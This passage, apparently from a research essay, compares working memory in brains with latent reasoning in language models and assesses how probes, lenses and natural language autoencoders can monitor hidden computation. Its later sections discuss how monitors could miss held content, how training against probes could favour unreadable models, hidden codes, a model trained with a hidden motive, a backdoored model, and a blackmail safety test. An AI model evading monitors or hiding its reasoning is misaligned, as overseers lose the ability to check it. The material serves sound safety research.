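Reasoning requires combining or transforming stored items as well as holding them. In Carmen's problem, the 30 has to be combined with the 40, and the synaptic equations suggest that a silent network could not do this. Without impulses, u and x at each synapse only drift back to their resting values, independently of other synapses, so the drift could not add two stored numbers or rotate a remembered angle. The neurons would have to fire, at least briefly, to turn one stored item into another.

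Researchers tested a version of this in 2019 by training recurrent networks with short-term synaptic plasticity on several working memory tasks. They didn't build in persistent activity, so the networks had learned any that appeared. The synapses could hold an item over a short delay if the task required nothing more, but persistent activity emerged when the task required changing the item. This activity increased with the amount of manipulation required.

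This goes further than the equations, which require firing only at the moment of change. It fits the evidence for persistent firing from prefrontal recordings reviewed in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025). Errors are more likely on trials with weaker delay activity, and persistent activity also tracks performance when experimenters vary the difficulty of a memory judgement. These correlations don't show whether the activity reflects keeping an item in memory or working on it.

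The human evidence comes mostly from items that people didn't consciously see. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) briefly flashed a square in one of 20 places and then masked it. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, 17 people had to say where it had been, guessing if necessary, and rate how clearly they had seen it. When they reported seeing nothing, they still picked the exact place 22.4% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. For squares they had seen, the figure was 69.1%.

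The researchers also recorded the brain's magnetic fields. For unseen squares, the signal tracked the location from about 180 to 504 milliseconds after the flash. The data from the delay were at least 21 times as likely if the signal carried no location information as if it did.

People might have seen some of these squares and mislabelled them as unseen, or guessed a location early and consciously remembered the guess. Either should have left the usual signs of conscious memory. On trials with a visible square, the power of brain rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles a second dropped for the whole delay. It didn't on unseen trials, even when the answer was right.

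It is less certain that brain activity carried no information about the location of unseen squares. Most of the analysis pooled correct and incorrect trials in which people had not seen the square, which would dilute any signal. In the correct trials alone, one region showed a faint trace of the location that was not statistically significant, possibly because there were too few trials. Even when people had seen the square and usually remembered its location, the location was detectable only intermittently, so the instrument evidently failed to detect some memories. Trübutschek and colleagues also cite brain scans suggesting that prefrontal activity may support unconscious memory.

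They proposed slowly decaying synaptic changes as the explanation, and also simulated them. But in a second experiment, people located unseen squares about as often after 4 seconds as with no delay. With the time constant of 1.5 seconds given above, facilitation would have fallen to 7% of its initial value by then. Such decaying changes could still explain the result if the brain only has to pick the group with the strongest synapses, since a weak trace can be enough when there is little noise. A longer-lasting change in the synapses would also explain the result.

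The follow-up, *Probing the limits of activity-silent non-conscious working memory* (2019), also tested whether people could manipulate what they held in memory. *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness* describes how people first kept the location in memory, and then a cue told them either to report it or to mentally rotate it clockwise or anticlockwise. They did better than chance on rotation even for unseen squares. But the rotation doesn't seem to have been unconscious. According to CEA's *Activity silent non conscious working memory at work*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, signs of conscious processing appeared at the time of the rotation even on unseen trials. Around the same time, the memory changed from a silent form to an active one, as it had in the trained networks.

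A finding in *Concurrent maintenance of both veridical and transformed working memory representations* seems to conflict with this. People mentally rotated an item by varying amounts, then saw a neutral flash during the delay. The EEG response to the flash carried information about both the original item and the imagined, rotated one. The researchers infer that the brain maintains an imagined item in much the same way as one it has seen. If the flash does reveal silent storage, which Barbosa and colleagues dispute, then the result of a manipulation can also be stored silently, although the rotation itself could still involve activity.

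The flash also revealed the original item, which the task no longer required, and its code was independent of the result's. Decoding an item from such a response therefore doesn't show whether it is the current result or a leftover from an earlier stage.

*Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* poses a stronger challenge to the results from the 2019 networks. It describes a network with no recurrent connections, so the neurons can't keep each other active, and information can pass from one moment to the next only through changes in the synapses. The network still processes sequences, which requires it to combine new inputs with stored ones. Manipulating stored information therefore doesn't always require activity that persists through the delay, although the network does respond to each input as it arrives.

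In each case, the information is active at the moment of computation. If latent reasoning worked the same way, Carmen's 30 could be inactive between the step that computes it and the step that adds it to 40, but it would have to be active at both.

### The key-value cache

A transformer's cache has this property by design, because the model cannot change an item while it is stored there. For example, to use the number 30 computed at the second latent step, the model has to read it from the cache into the residual stream of the current step.

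How much of it arrives depends on the attention weights, which the layer computes from the current query q and each position's key k, both with D entries:

score = q · k / √D

weight of position i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score) over all positions

Suppose only one of 20 positions holds the 30. If all scores are equal, that position gets 1/20, or 5%, of the attention. If its score is 6 and the others are 0, it gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19) = 403.4 / 422.4, or 95.5%. With 2,000 positions, a score of 6 would give it only 16.8%, and it would need a score of about 10.7 to reach 95.5%.

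These weights determine what a probe on the current stream can find. Suppose that at 95.5% attention the retrieved signal is strong enough for a probe to tell two possible values apart 97.7% of the time, as in the earlier example with a signal of 2σ. At 5% attention, the signal is about a nineteenth as strong. If the noise stays the same, the probe is right 54.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. With a weight near zero, the probe would find nothing, even though the cached value would be unchanged. The weight differs because the query differs, and the model computes a new query at every step.

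Even when the model retrieves the item, the item may not appear at every layer. It enters the residual stream at the layer that looks it up, and later layers can turn it into something else, such as the sum 70, before the final layer's output. A probe on the final vector of each latent step, which Coconut feeds back, could therefore miss the 30 even at the step that uses it.

Some evidence suggests that CODI relies on this store. In Liang and Pan's small models, the answer position usually needed access to only one early latent step, and it read that step's cached keys and values. A lookup in the cache would also explain why the 30 disappeared from Coconut's top tokens partway through Carmen's problem and then returned, but so would a copy in the stream that the logit lens couldn't read.

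### Keys and values in brains

In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue that biological memory works on a similar principle. Keys are addresses used to find memories, and values are the contents of those memories. Separating the two lets a system use keys that are easy to tell apart and values that are detailed. They propose that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, stores keys, and the neocortex stores values. How neurons would implement this is an open question.

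A set of synapses can do the job in a simple way. Each time the system stores a pair, it adds the product of key and value to a matrix of connection strengths, M. Presenting a query q then returns

qM = (q · k₁)v₁ + (q · k₂)v₂ + …

This is attention without the step that turns scores into weights. Suppose 30 is stored under the key (1, 0) and 40 under the key (0, 1). The matrix is then the column (30, 40), and the query (1, 0) returns 30. If the second key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the column becomes (54, 32), and the same query returns 54 because the overlap between the keys adds 0.6 × 40. Neither 30 nor 40 now appears in the matrix, but anyone who knows both keys can solve for them: 32 / 0.8 = 40, and 54 − 0.6 × 40 = 30.

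Gershman and colleagues think that retrieval limits memory more than storage does. They say there is no decisive evidence that the brain ever permanently loses information it has stored. On this view, information can remain stored in the brain even when the brain cannot read it.

A transformer's cache differs from synaptic storage in several ways, most of which help a monitor. The cache keeps each position's key and value separately, while synapses superimpose many memories in the same connections. A cached value doesn't change as more tokens are processed unless the software deletes or compresses it, whereas facilitation decays by 63% in 1.5 seconds. Reading the cache leaves it unchanged, but the impulses that retrieve a facilitated item also alter its synapses. A cached value can also be a vector the model has never produced before, while the synapses in the 2008 theory can only mark which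 of several familiar items came up recently.

Most important, a researcher with access to the model can copy the whole cache exactly. Nobody can do that with the synapses of a living brain, which is why neuroscientists use flashes and magnetic pulses. The researcher still has to decode the copy, which is large. In the GPT-2 version of CODI, with 12 layers and six latent steps, the latent steps alone leave 72 pairs of key and value vectors, and the 30 could be in any of them or spread over several.

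### A variable the output layer cannot see

A model can also carry information in the current vector that the usual readings miss. In Lam-Muir's looped model, it was unclear whether the intermediate entities were absent or just invisible to the output layer. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) found that the vector's length is certainly present but invisible to that layer.

Many models normalise the final vector before they apply the output layer, dividing it by the typical size of its entries. The vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.85, 1.13), so they produce the same scores for every token. The logit lens usually includes this normalisation and therefore also cannot distinguish vectors that differ only in length.

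In a looped model, the length still matters for what happens next. In the design that Sharma and Vu studied, each loop computes

h_new = h + B(norm(h))

where B stands for the layers' computation. The layers see only the normalised vector, but the model adds their output to the full one. If that output points partly along h, the vector gets longer in every loop. Training doesn't correct this directly, because changing the length has no immediate effect on the model's prediction. The predictions of later loops depend on it slightly, but that influence shrinks as the vector grows.

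Sharma and Vu trained models of 44 and 129 million parameters with four loops and checked the prediction after every loop. The vector's average final length reached 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger one. When the output layer read the vector without normalising it, the lengths were 44 and 77. Keeping the normalisation but adding a penalty for length reduced them to 17 and 22, so the growth came from the lack of a training signal for length. The growth also isn't inevitable in looped models, because normalising the vector between loops removes its length from the computation.

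The growth made looping less useful, because adding an output of ordinary size to a very long vector hardly changes its direction, and the output layer uses only the direction. The models with the longest vectors predicted almost equally well after one loop and after four, so they gained little from the extra loops.

Sharma and Vu ran a clamp test to find out whether the length also carried useful information. After the first loop, they rescaled each token's vector to its first-loop length before the model decoded it or fed it back. The final length fell to 40% of its usual value in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Prediction loss rose by only 0.0004 and 0.0005, which raises perplexity, a standard measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by about 0.04% to 0.05%.

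So the experiment found a hidden variable but did not find any content stored in it. Sharma and Vu conclude only that removing the accumulated growth does little harm, not that every change in length is useless. The clamp preserved whatever information the length already held after the first loop, and an average over ordinary text could hide an effect that matters for only a few tokens. A monitor can check this variable more easily than most, since computing a vector's length takes one line of code.

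## What a language model holds in mind while it writes something else

The closest thing to a delay task for a large language model comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the model's residual stream in the middle of the word "crookedly". Across a range of layers, the top-ranked word was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes ranked high too. In the last few layers, "edly", the rest of "crookedly", replaced the fruit names.

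In another version, the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 while it copied the same sentence. At the same point in "crookedly", the early layers showed "arithmetic" and "math", later ones showed "nine", and still later ones showed "seven". Like Carmen's 30, the nine is an intermediate result that the model needs to get to seven but never writes down. Both numbers appear at a single token position as the vector passes up through the layers, so this calculation needs no latent steps.

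Unlike a monkey in a delay task, the model can look up the instruction in its cache at every token and work out the answer again. It also doesn't have to give the answer at the end. The experiment therefore shows that content unrelated to the text can be present while the model writes, but not that the model has to carry it from one token to the next.

The model also has limited control over this content. Without any instruction, the target words almost never came first. But they came first nearly as often when the prompt only mentioned the topic as when it told the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model that the topic was irrelevant to the task made them much rarer, while telling it not to think about the topic had about the same effect as only mentioning it.

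A replication of an earlier experiment on Claude measured how closely the residual stream pointed in a concept's direction while a model copied a sentence. In all 14 open models tested, which ranged from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters and included the Qwen3 family, the concept was more strongly present when the prompt said to think about it than when the prompt said not to. The difference showed no clear trend with model size, so a simple mechanism may be enough to explain it, such as attention giving extra weight to whatever the prompt marks as important. In the largest Qwen3 models, the signal usually faded by the last layer, so a probe there would have missed it. Two Qwen3 models could not hide from a deception probe, even when the prompt told them to suppress the signal.

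### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues read these words with the J-lens, which Wang and Reid adapted for looped models. In the original version, the earlier state is the vector h at layer ℓ and position t, and the later state is the final layer's vector at that position and every later one, t′:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The lens then applies the model's usual normalisation and its output matrix W, and turns the scores into probabilities:

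lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

A word ranks high if vectors like this one tend to make the model say it, now or later. In any one text, changing the vector might promote a word for reasons specific to that text, but averaging over many texts removes most of these effects.

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged. Suppose the output layer scores "orange" by a vector's second entry, but a middle layer represents oranges in the first entry. The logit lens gives the middle-layer vector (1, 0) a score of 0 for "orange". If raising the first entry in the middle layer raises the second entry at the output layer by 0.8 times as much, and has no other effect, J_ℓ turns (1, 0) into (0, 0.8). Ignoring normalisation, the J-lens score is then 0.8.

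The tuned lens tends to skip to the answer because it is trained to match the model's final output. On a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below 58% of the depth it produced only fragments such as "vah".

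Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens did best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. However, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word. A lens can therefore predict the output well but be poor at revealing the intermediate steps that lead to it.

### What the readable part does

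Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer. To measure how much of a concept's vector these directions capture, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's vector for a concept, such as a particular sport, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the result with a sum of 16 J-lens directions. This sum, the part the J-lens can read, accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

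Next, they asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its chosen item with another from the same category, using either the readable part of the two items' concept vectors or the rest, at equal strength. They counted the swap as a success if the new item, which hadn't been among the model's ten most likely answers, moved into the top five.

This result follows partly from the method, because the J-lens picks directions for their effect on the model's output. A second test is more informative because the model never outputs the swapped concept. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe direction for the intermediate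 concept without using the J-lens, then split it in the same way. The readable part had roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a swap counted as a success only if the matching answer ranked first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming the chosen item | Answering from an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| The words' J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The readable part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
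| The rest, with the readable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the rest of the vector affects these answers mostly by changing the readable part in later layers. The model also seems to use the intermediate concept to compute the answer, because swapping the concept worked best in earlier layers than the ones where swapping the answer worked best. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", which would make the swap trivial.

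In another set of trials, swapping one country for another gave the right new capital, language or continent in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping number words never worked (0 of 48). The model may calculate with small numbers using directions that the J-lens doesn't read, or its codes for them may differ from those for the number words. Yet when Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order, and activation patching showed that the same layers mattered for each step. So the lens can show an intermediate result correctly even if intervening on its direction for that number is a poor way to change the calculation.

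### Information in use that the lens does not show

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model the same short passage after two different instructions, either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text, such as its tense. When the model had to name the tense, "past" appeared in the lens while it read the passage. When it only had to continue the passage, "past" never appeared, even though the continuation was correctly in the past tense. The same happened with parts of speech, dialect and tone.

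A test with line lengths shows that this difference affects what the model does. The model read passages with line breaks at a regular width and continued them, breaking its own lines at about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens as it did this, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed nothing. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. When asked for only the first letter of the number, it answered F, and the swap changed that to S. The model could evidently use the line length in two ways, only one of which involved the directions that the lens reads.

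This resembles the human studies in which an item stayed active in a pattern that the decoder didn't cover. The model is using the tense or the line length while the lens doesn't show it, and the property is still in the current vector. With the J-lens directions removed, a linear probe for tense responded to a real past-tense sentence by about six standard deviations, while "past" ranked far down in the lens. There is a weaker resemblance to the studies in which an unattended item becomes readable again once a cue tells people they will need it, because people don't need that item while it is unreadable.

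Two other experiments come closer to testing unattended items. In one, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits and evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence. In the example Gurnee and colleagues show, the fruit appeared at the token "ook" and the answer at "on". When one task was readable at a token, the other was also readable there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. When the model had to concentrate on two simple topics instead, both were readable at the same token about as often as their control predicted. A monitor that read a single token could therefore miss something readable a few tokens earlier.

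In the other experiment, the model read lists of 80 unrelated words. At any comma, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far across the middle and later layers, and only one or two in any single layer. It no longer showed the others, but the cache still held what the model had computed when it read them. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to silent storage in synapses.

The researchers interpret the readable part as a "global workspace". In global workspace theory, from neuroscience, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences, but the name has drawn criticism. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel objects that the method can't be falsified as a way of tracking consciousness.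 *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* summarises his case as being that the study drops most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally go with being reportable.

That objection matters little to someone who only wants to read the model. Hoel's other objection, that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, is more relevant, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge it. The J-lens still works better than the logit lens in earlier layers, and swaps along its directions change answers more often.

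A bigger problem for a monitor is that nobody can predict which computations the lens will show. Gurnee and colleagues call the ones that bypass it "automatic", but they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as bypassing the lens, so the label can't be used to predict which ones will. The lens also shows only concepts that fit in one token, and a list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate.

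### A choice that the model never writes down

In all these tests, the prompt contains the item or enough information to work it out. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) left out both in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*. Their prompt asked a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and included a ready-made reply in which the model confirmed that it had one. They then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" 200 times, and did the same for each of the other numbers.

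A model that had settled on 7 would say yes to 7 every time and no to every other number, so the ten rates of "yes" would add up to 1. For seven of the 17 models, the sum was exactly 0, because they said no to every number. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came close to 1, with a sum of 1.085, but that was probably luck, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.005 when it was 1 to 40.

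In the second test, a model had to imagine an object and then compare it with others, answering up to 250 questions. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games and GPT-4o in 173. Someone with an object in mind can answer each question by thinking of it, but a model without one has to make each new answer consistent with all its earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

In the third test, a number trick, the models had to imagine four numbers, then shuffle and discard them following instructions that always leave two equal numbers. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, ended up with a matching pair in 39.3% of attempts, compared with 10% for guessing. In 48 of its 59 successes the number was 7, so these successes may mostly reflect a bias toward 7.

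Huang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and looked only at their answers. A model could have a number in its vectors and still answer no, either because the number doesn't affect its answer or because it tends to deny such guesses. Gurnee and colleagues provide a little evidence from inside a newer model, Sonnet 4.5. In seven prompts, they asked it to think of an item without revealing it yet. The item it eventually named was usually at or near the top of the J-lens while the model was still reading the request. This typically didn't happen in the version from before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant.

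This doesn't show that the model kept its choice. If it has a favourite, such as 7, the favourite could rank high from the start, and the model would name it even if it chose again from scratch when asked. A better test would swap the item only at the point where the model chooses, then ask several questions about it. If the model stored the choice and used it, all its later answers should fit the new item.

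### Turning vectors into sentences

A ranked list of words leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe vectors in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a vector h and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and has to produce a vector ĥ as close to the original as possible. Training minimises the average of

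‖h − ĥ‖²

The more of the vector's content a text captures, the better the reconstruction should be. The score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average vector and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code that hides meaning in word choice or punctuation. To make this less likely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the plain meaning.

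On five tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's traits, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

Researchers can also use the descriptions to help change what a model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its vector at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, edited related words, and turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own vector. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. The planned rhyme was therefore at least partly in the vector before the model began the second line.

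In another case, the model held an answer while it waited for a tool. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question and later looked that answer up. Results from a separate method, which traces influences inside the model, supported this explanation and showed that the model attended more to its own earlier answer than to the tool's result. This is good evidence that the cache can hold an unwritten result until the model needs it.

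However, the descriptions often contain plausible mistakes. The NLA's description of the rabbit couplet included a quoted line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt, and its description of a text on Korean history included a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

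Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. People can catch an invented quotation by comparing it with the prompt, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning that way. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer something that the model under study never worked out, just as a powerful probe can learn to solve a task itself.

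For these reasons, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends confirming important findings by other methods. It also reports a test on a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated investigators without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% without one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the motive with an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model, but an NLA that read a layer two-thirds of the way up showed only some of the habits that the motive produced.

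An NLA may be able to read parts of a vector that the J-lens misses. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into the part that the J-lens reads and the remainder, and inserting each into the model. The model denied noticing anything when given the remainder, but Viswanath reports that the remainder still had causal effects and that an NLA could read it. If this informal result on one model holds up, neither the J-lens nor the model's own reports would reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

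NLAs take too much compute to run on everything a model writes. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Reading only a sample can miss a lot. In a safety test where Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response. It detected the model's suspicion that this was a test less often than the model stated that suspicion in its response. The NLA found no sign of it even on the tokens right next to those statements.

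## What the findings mean for monitors that use probes

The readability of latent reasoning became a practical question on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model Astra with recurrent depth, the looped design that Huginn uses. According to Hashim, the report relied on one anonymous source. Fortune (2026) describes the technique as covering only part of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that the model loops, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred Hashim to that reply. About a week later Raschka, who writes about model architectures, still treated the design as a rumour.

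OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that monitors reading only the chain of thought detect less, mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning with less content. Astra is also better at controlling how it writes its reasoning. When instructed to reason in a particular way, for example in alternating upper- and lower-case letters, it complied in 60.9% of traces of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do without writing anything may have grown about tenfold.

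The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning is in dispute. OpenAI is "quite confident" that it isn't architecture, and Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Gizmodo, attributes the wider drop in monitorability to more capable models and not to "architecture changes". In November, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, called the cause unclear but found the public evidence consistent with greater depth playing a significant part. The outside assessments OpenAI published with the model concern its behaviour, so they don't show how it is built.

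When a model writes less, a text monitor has less to read. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring, which uses probes and similar tools.

### From brains to models, premise by premise

Brains keep items they still need in forms that ordinary decoders miss, and trained models may do the same. Because monitors use similar decoders, a monitor might find nothing while a model is holding what the monitor is supposed to detect.

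There is good evidence that a particular decoder applied to a particular signal can miss an item that a brain is holding in memory. Wolff and colleagues couldn't read the unattended angle in EEG voltage, but Barbosa and colleagues later read it in alpha power. A decoder trained on activity from before a distractor also did much worse on activity from after it. The stronger claim, that a needed item can leave no trace in any activity, remains unproven. But a monitor usually applies a single decoder to a single signal, so it could miss what a model holds in memory even if the stronger claim is false.

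The evidence for models is mixed. Sesodia and colleagues' probes found nodes that the output layer no longer showed, and ordinary probes mostly missed a digit that Ouro still carried. In Coconut and CODI, however, researchers recover many intermediate results, and when early results are missing from a long chain, the model most likely took a shortcut. Models also have less need than brains to change how they store a memory. A brain may need to do so to protect an item from new input that arrives through the same connections, but a Coconut-style model stores each latent step in its own place in the cache. Looped models do overwrite their state, so they are more like brains in this respect.

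If developers penalise a model whenever a probe raises an alarm, training may favour versions of the model that the probe can't read, a problem that doesn't arise when researchers record from monkeys' brains with electrodes.

The third premise holds for the mathematics, since many monitors are the same linear classifiers that neuroscientists use, but the task often differs. A working memory experiment tests which of several items someone remembers, while a safety monitor may only have to predict whether an answer will be harmful. Traces of that harmfulness can appear at dozens of tokens, and the monitor has to detect only one of them.

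The comparison with brains is weakest on access, since a developer, unlike a neuroscientist, can save everything and run the same problem again. Each layer computes the keys and values it caches from the residual stream at the same position, so a developer who saves every layer's vector at every latent step has all the information those steps put in the cache. For the GPT-2 version of CODI, that is 12 layers × 6 steps × 768 entries = 55,296 numbers per problem. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 entries per vector would produce 10 billion numbers over 10,000 tokens, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storage becomes a real limit.

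Even with complete access to the vector, someone has to know which variable to look for, collect correctly labeled examples, and choose a decoder that can read the encoding. A linear probe, for instance, fails on the XOR example. The developer also controls access to the vector, whereas anyone who receives a written chain of thought can read it.

### Monitoring written and latent reasoning side by side

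*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four kinds of model based on Llama-3.2-1B. One answers immediately, one writes out its steps, and the other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, each use six latent steps. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI trained with a second model, a decoder that must reconstruct each written step from the matching latent vector.

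The monitors had to detect when a model relied on a hint. Ferreira and colleagues ran each question twice, once unchanged and once with an added sentence in which the user suggested an answer. If the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they counted that as reliance. The monitors saw only the run with the hint.

The hints always gave the correct answer, which made the task harder for the monitors. A model rarely reaches the same wrong answer as a hint by itself, so a monitor could have detected reliance on wrong hints just by checking whether the model's answer matched. With correct hints, a match might only mean that the model solved the problem itself.

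The original latent models were unsuitable for this test on arithmetic because they didn't follow the hints. CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four models to exploit hints and saved versions that relied on the hints to different degrees. The final CODI versions scored 94.5% with the hint and 54.4% without it.

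One type of monitor was a language model fine-tuned to read text. It saw the question and the answer, plus the written reasoning if there was any. For the latent models, it could also see a translation of the latent vectors, either the logit lens's ten top tokens for each vector or the output of SIM-CoT's decoder. The other type was a probe on the model's activity at the answer tokens, which combined readings from six layers. The table shows each monitor's average AUC on the kind of data it was trained on and on a new dataset of the same general type. (The first and third columns of scores are calculated from rounded figures, so they may be off by 0.01.)

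| Model and monitor | Arithmetic | New arithmetic | Common-sense questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning, text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, answer text only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI, logit lens text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
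| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, logit lens text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, written reasoning helped because it often contradicted the answer. In one example, the model's steps ended in 80, but it answered 60. Such mismatches appeared in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On the common-sense questions, the gap was smaller, at 26% and 7%, because a model can easily write a plausible reason for whichever option the user prefers. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a mismatch by swapping in the reasoning from another question, the text monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

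Translating the latent vectors with the logit lens nearly closed the gap on arithmetic, where the lens often showed numbers from the calculation. On the common-sense questions, the lens mostly produced fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder did no better on those questions, even though it was trained on written steps. Its translations all followed the same empty pattern, beginning with "People".

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. The results support this for reliance on hints. They are much weaker evidence on whether anyone can read latent steps, because the probe did just as well on the model that had no reasoning steps. The probe read the answer tokens, so its signal didn't need to come from the latent vectors. When the researchers limited the probe to the latent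 steps, it still found some signal and usually beat the logit lens text on arithmetic, but it generally scored lower on the common-sense questions.

The drop on new questions would also worry anyone planning to deploy such a probe. The score for SIM-CoT's probe fell to 0.53, almost chance. All the models were small, the researchers had trained them to rely on hints, and none of them looped. No one trained a model to evade the probes either, and Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on a model's internal activity defeated similar probes.

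They also cite Ramjee, who tested something closer to what a safety monitor would need to do. Ramjee gave a Coconut-style model a hidden backdoor and found that probes on its continuous vectors could detect misaligned reasoning even when the answer looked fine.

### Following a probe over time

A monitor that reads a single vector depends on reading it at the right moment. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) instead ran a probe at every token of a model's written reasoning and studied how the probe's output changed, which they call a probe trajectory. They used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the probe had to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the answer would be harmful.

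Probes that read only the last token had an average AUC of 0.72. Their output, a probability between 0 and 1, jumped by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Probes that combined all the tokens so far did much better, with 0.913 for averaging and 0.925 for a running maximum, which keeps the highest value that each entry of the processed vector has reached:

zₜ = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₜ)

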